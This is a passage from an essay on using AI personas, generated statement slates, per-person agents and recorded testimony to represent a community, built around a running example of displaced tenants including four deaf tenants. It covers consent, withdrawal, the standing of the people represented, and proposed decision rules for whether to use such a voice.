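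A government or public landlord may also owe people a consultation. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, argues that asking a model what a community would say cannot fulfil a government's duty to consult that community, because people have "not only opinions but political standing". Neuman calls such representation "technocratic ventriloquism". The argument is brief, and moral rather than legal, but there is good reason to accept it. Tenants in a consultation can question a plan, bargain over it or refuse it. A model can at best predict what they would have said, and it can't agree to anything on their behalf.

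Neuman still sees uses for simulated people, such as spotting who might experience a policy differently or what they might object to. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which simulated Canadians' reactions to their country's AI strategy, similarly concludes that such simulations can show where a policy might run into trouble but cannot replace consulting Indigenous communities, displaced workers or people without digital access.

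### The case for a voice

Albrecht proposes judging a persona by asking what would happen without it. Without Ask Amina, the simulated refugee, Albrecht says aid agencies would have only traditional surveys or, in some places, no data. Interviewing people may be impossible in a war zone or too slow during an epidemic, as it was in the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016. Surveys also have faults. Interpreters in humanitarian work are seldom professionals, people may tell an outsider who controls aid something different from what they would tell a friend, and those who most need help may never join a focus group. A persona can answer in the listener's language without an interpreter, at little cost. Albrecht recommends using it alongside surveys where both are possible, partly to check answers that seem improbable.

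This is a reasonable case, but it compares Amina with the wrong alternative. Amina's answers draw on reports and articles that aid workers would have anyway, so the fair comparison is between an hour spent questioning Amina and an hour spent reading what refugees told earlier researchers. The case is also strongest where no survey is possible, but there nobody can check the answers. Albrecht could grade Amina only because surveys existed. In a new epidemic, the reports and articles would also predate the epidemic that people wanted to ask about.

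A voice is more useful when researchers can no longer reach the people who gave testimony. It may also protect witnesses, since a tenant who fears her landlord can be included in "some of us" without giving her name. That works less well for the four deaf tenants, who are easy to identify. A member of staff could keep asking the voice questions ("Did any of you work nights?") until only one tenant fitted. Hiding every experience reported by fewer than, say, five people would prevent some of this, but it would also leave out the deaf tenants. It is better to show them what the voice would say and let them choose.

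Standing matters less when nobody treats the answers as evidence of what a community wants. Albrecht also built Ask Abdalla, a simulated commander in one of Sudan's warring forces, so that negotiators could practise. Otherwise they would rehearse with colleagues who may know little about such commanders. Negotiators could still learn the wrong tactics from an inaccurate persona, but they wouldn't be using it to decide what Abdalla's side is owed.

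Simulated people can also help a group notice whom it has forgotten. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tested this with 19 students at a three-day assembly on making their campus more sustainable. Software transcribed the students' discussions and simulated the kinds of people who were missing, such as a local shopkeeper or a member of the university's facilities staff. The students said this led them to discuss perspectives they had missed, and some groups adopted questions about the cost to small businesses. But they rejected most of the questions the software generated, often because they found them too general. One student warned that the tool might become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices".

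Fulay and Roy had no comparison group and did not ask shopkeepers or facilities staff whether the personas represented them well. The university could also have invited some of these people. A persona that makes students think of the facilities staff is useful, provided that someone then talks to the staff.

### Several statements instead of one

If one voice isn't suitable, the developer can publish a slate, a short list of statements that together represent the community. *Generative Social Choice*, by Fish, Gölz and colleagues, describes a way to write one with a mathematical guarantee. The researchers asked 100 Americans how far chatbots should adapt to their users, and a language model helped turn the replies into five statements. They then surveyed another 100 people and matched each statement to 20 of them. 75 people said their statement captured their opinion perfectly, and 18 said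 it mostly did.

The guarantee protects any group that is large enough and agrees enough. Let n be the number of people and k the number of statements. Each statement is matched to an equal share of the people, as nearly as possible. Now take any group S with

|S| ≥ n/k

and suppose that some possible statement, on the slate or not, would get a rating of at least θ from every member of S. Then at least one member of S must be matched to a statement on the slate that she rates θ or higher.

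For 40 tenants and five statements, n/k is 8, so the eight relieved tenants are just enough for the guarantee to apply, and the four deaf tenants are too few. Fish and colleagues build the slate in rounds. In each round in this example, the model looks for the statement whose eighth-highest rating among the remaining tenants is as high as possible. The process then matches the eight tenants who like that statement most to it and removes them from later rounds.

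Suppose tenants give high ratings only to statements about their own main experience. The first four rounds produce three statements about lost neighbours and one about relief, leaving eight tenants: four who lost their neighbours and the four who are deaf. The last statement has to please the least satisfied of those eight, so the model may well choose something vague like "The move was hard on us." That statement would be the one representing the deaf tenants, but it would not describe their experience.

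With ten statements, n/k falls to 4, and the process produces seven statements about lost neighbours, two about relief and one about not being told. In general, the guarantee covers a group of g people only if the slate has at least n/g statements, so covering an experience shared by 1 percent of a community would take at least 100 statements.

Even then, the guarantee ensures a good match for only one member of the group. It also assumes that the model can predict everyone's ratings perfectly and find the best possible statement, which real models only approximate. The model must also be able to read enough accounts at once. Fish and colleagues prove that, for five statements drawn from 10,000 accounts, no process can guarantee representation if each attempt to write a statement can use only 1,600 accounts, unless people's preferences have a regular structure that makes sampling reliable.

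The figure of 93 out of 100 needs the same caution as an average coverage score. With five statements for 100 people, the guarantee protects only groups of 20 or more, so the seven who felt less well represented might have had nothing in common, or they might all have shared an experience that the slate left out. Also, the survey asked for opinions about chatbots, and people may be harder to satisfy when the subject is something that happened to them.

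### One agent per person

Another option is to give every tenant a separate agent, so that four of the 40 agents describe what happened to the deaf tenants. Each tenant can then refuse or withdraw consent without affecting anyone else's agent. But each agent's quality depends on the record behind it. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used survey records from a South Korean public deliberation that gave each person's age, sex, province, occupation, party and first answer, but not whether they were deaf. Each tenant's agent should therefore have her full interview.

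*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) gives developers reasons not to let the agents discuss the move and report what they agree on. It finds that models can follow the procedures of a good discussion, but don't bring genuinely different perspectives to it or learn to integrate them when told to. It also notes that simulated discussions tend to pull opinions towards a baseline. A meeting of 40 agents might therefore lose the deaf tenants' complaint even though four agents began with it.

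### Letting people be heard

A summary tied to quotations avoids the problem of who "I" refers to. For example, a statement that four deaf tenants were told nothing can appear above the quotation "I saw the vans before I saw a letter." Tenants can read the whole summary before the landlord does, whereas nobody can read every answer an interactive voice might give. However, staff may not read to the end, particularly if the most common topics come first.

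The same AI tools can also help members of a community talk to each other, as *Conversation Networks* (Roy, Lessig and Tang, 2025) proposes. The paper describes residents who trade insults online about a zoning law but begin to listen once they meet face to face.

Recordings can help in a similar way. For *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) had an AI interviewer talk to 90 people in the United States about their lives, the minimum wage and whether companies should favour local applicants. Users of the resulting tool, Agora, write a policy, and a model predicts from each person's transcript how much they would support it. Clicking a person's picture plays 60 to 90 seconds of their recorded words. When users change the policy, the model makes new predictions and chooses new clips.

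In a test of Agora, 44 students wrote policies, with a bonus for those that got the most predicted support. Some students could open the profiles and hear the recordings, while a control group saw only how support was distributed. Students with access to the recordings rated their own understanding of others higher, averaging 5.60 against 4.72 in the control group. Their policies also acknowledged other perspectives more often, scoring 0.59 against 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overall quality of their policies was higher too, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

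Predicted support was about the same for both groups, at 70 to 75 percent. Some students without the recordings reached that level by making their policies vaguer, and one described "trying to convolute the statement". A voice that says "the move was hard on us" has the same fault.

Ravi and colleagues found that the model's predictions matched interviewees' earlier survey answers 82 percent of the time. That average doesn't show whether the errors fell mostly on people with unusual views. It also covers only the two original policies, so nobody checked the predictions for the versions students wrote. One student added a subsidy for small businesses and complained that the model "acted like it never existed".

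Agora selects clips that support whatever stance the model predicted, so if the prediction is wrong, listeners may hear a real person apparently arguing for something she opposes. That could do more harm than a wrong prediction in a written summary. A tenants' version should play fixed clips that each tenant has approved. With 90 seconds per tenant, staff could hear all 40 in an hour. If they listened to only a few at random, they might miss all the deaf tenants. The deaf tenants would need video, since the voice on their recordings is the interpreter's.

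| Form | What happens to the deaf tenants' experience | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One voice that says "we" | It appears in every answer, if the voice passes its tests | Staff may treat the voice as the tenants' representative |
| Slate of five statements | It may disappear into a vague statement | No guarantee for groups of fewer than eight |
| Slate of ten statements | One statement is about it, if the model rates statements correctly | Seven of the ten are about lost neighbours |
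| One agent per tenant | Four agents describe it | Staff have to choose one of those four |
| Summary with quotations | It appears with its number and in the tenants' own words | Staff may not read that far, and quotations may identify people |
| Recordings | Staff see the tenants tell it themselves | No anonymity |

### The right to approve, change or withdraw

Albrecht recommends that refugee-led organisations from Darfur review Amina and share in decisions about it for as long as the system exists, with the money and technical knowledge they need to do so. In a later blog post, Albrecht adds the right to reject a persona, and warns that personas could otherwise create "an illusion of community engagement".

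Townsend and Lupin observe that someone can become a group's spokesperson just by taking on the role, if nobody objects. If a model speaks for tenants, their silence would count as approval only if every tenant had heard the model's voice, knew what the landlord would use it for and could object without risk. Townsend and Lupin also describe people whom others treat as spokespersons even though they and the group protest. In Stanford Humanities and Sciences' *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others*, Salkin gives the example of the only Black person in a room, whom others treat as speaking for all Black people. A notice saying "this program does not represent the tenants" may therefore do little to stop staff from treating it as if it did.

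A vote of all tenants can't settle everything either, because the 28 who lost their neighbours could outvote everyone else. The decisions should belong to different people:

| Decision | Who makes it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the block has a voice at all | All tenants, after trying it | Keep it from staff until they agree |
| Whether one interview stays in the archive | The tenant who gave it | Remove it, and retrain any model that learned from it |
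| How the voice describes an experience | The tenants who had it | Change the wording or leave the experience out |
| Whether the voice continues | All tenants, at a fixed date or when enough of them ask | Switch it off and tell staff to stop relying on saved answers |

Withdrawal is easiest when the interviews are in the prompt, because deleting one takes effect in the next conversation. A fine-tuned model keeps what it learned, so before collecting any testimony, the developer should choose a method that allows withdrawal. If the deaf tenants withdraw, the voice can no longer say "we" for the whole block. It should say that it doesn't speak for everyone, and identify those who left only if they agree.

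### Decision rules

The evaluator can work through the questions below in order. Questions about standing come first because no test score can make up for a "no" to one of them. The rules are a proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether they lead to better decisions.

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does the voice offer something that asking people or reading their words would not? | Do not use it |
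| Have the tenants tried it, learned its purpose and agreed to it? | Do not use it |
| Will the landlord still consult tenants directly about decisions that affect them? | Do not use it |
| Is a named person answerable for it, with the power to correct it or switch it off? | Do not use it |
| Can the evaluator trace the claims in its answers to testimony? | Repair and retest; if it still invents things, do not use it |
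| Does every experience in the specification reach its pass mark? | Repair and retest; if one still fails, replace it with several voices |
| Do the tenants who had each experience accept one voice for all of them? | Replace it with several voices |
| Did everyone in the community have a chance to testify, and is confidence in the main claims at least moderate? | Use it with stated limits |

The landlord can use a voice that gets a "yes" to every question, but only for the purpose tenants agreed to. If they approved it for training new staff, the landlord would need to ask them again before using it to plan repairs.

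The tenants' voice would probably qualify for "use with stated limits" at most, because nobody interviewed the lodgers and confidence in the claim about the wiring is low. Its limits should appear in the answers they affect, since staff may never read a notice on the opening page.

Several voices make sense if one voice keeps blending grief with relief after repairs, or if the deaf tenants don't want to be mentioned only briefly in somebody else's answer. They might prefer to sign their own statement on video, which staff would watch before using the voice. Each new voice needs its own tests, because it can also hide differences within a smaller group. Seven of the eight relieved tenants lived on the ground floor, so a voice for "the relieved tenants" might leave out the experience of the one who lived upstairs.

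The pass mark should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. Eighteen good answers out of 20 are consistent with a true rate from 70 to 97 percent, which may be enough for a training exercise. If staff will use the voice to plan how to warn people about the next flood, the evaluator should want at least 59 good answers in a row, which would give 95 percent confidence that fewer than one answer in 20 is bad. The evaluator should repeat the tests whenever the developer changes the model, the instructions or the archive. Even if the voice passes, staff should still ask the four deaf tenants how they want to receive the next warning.
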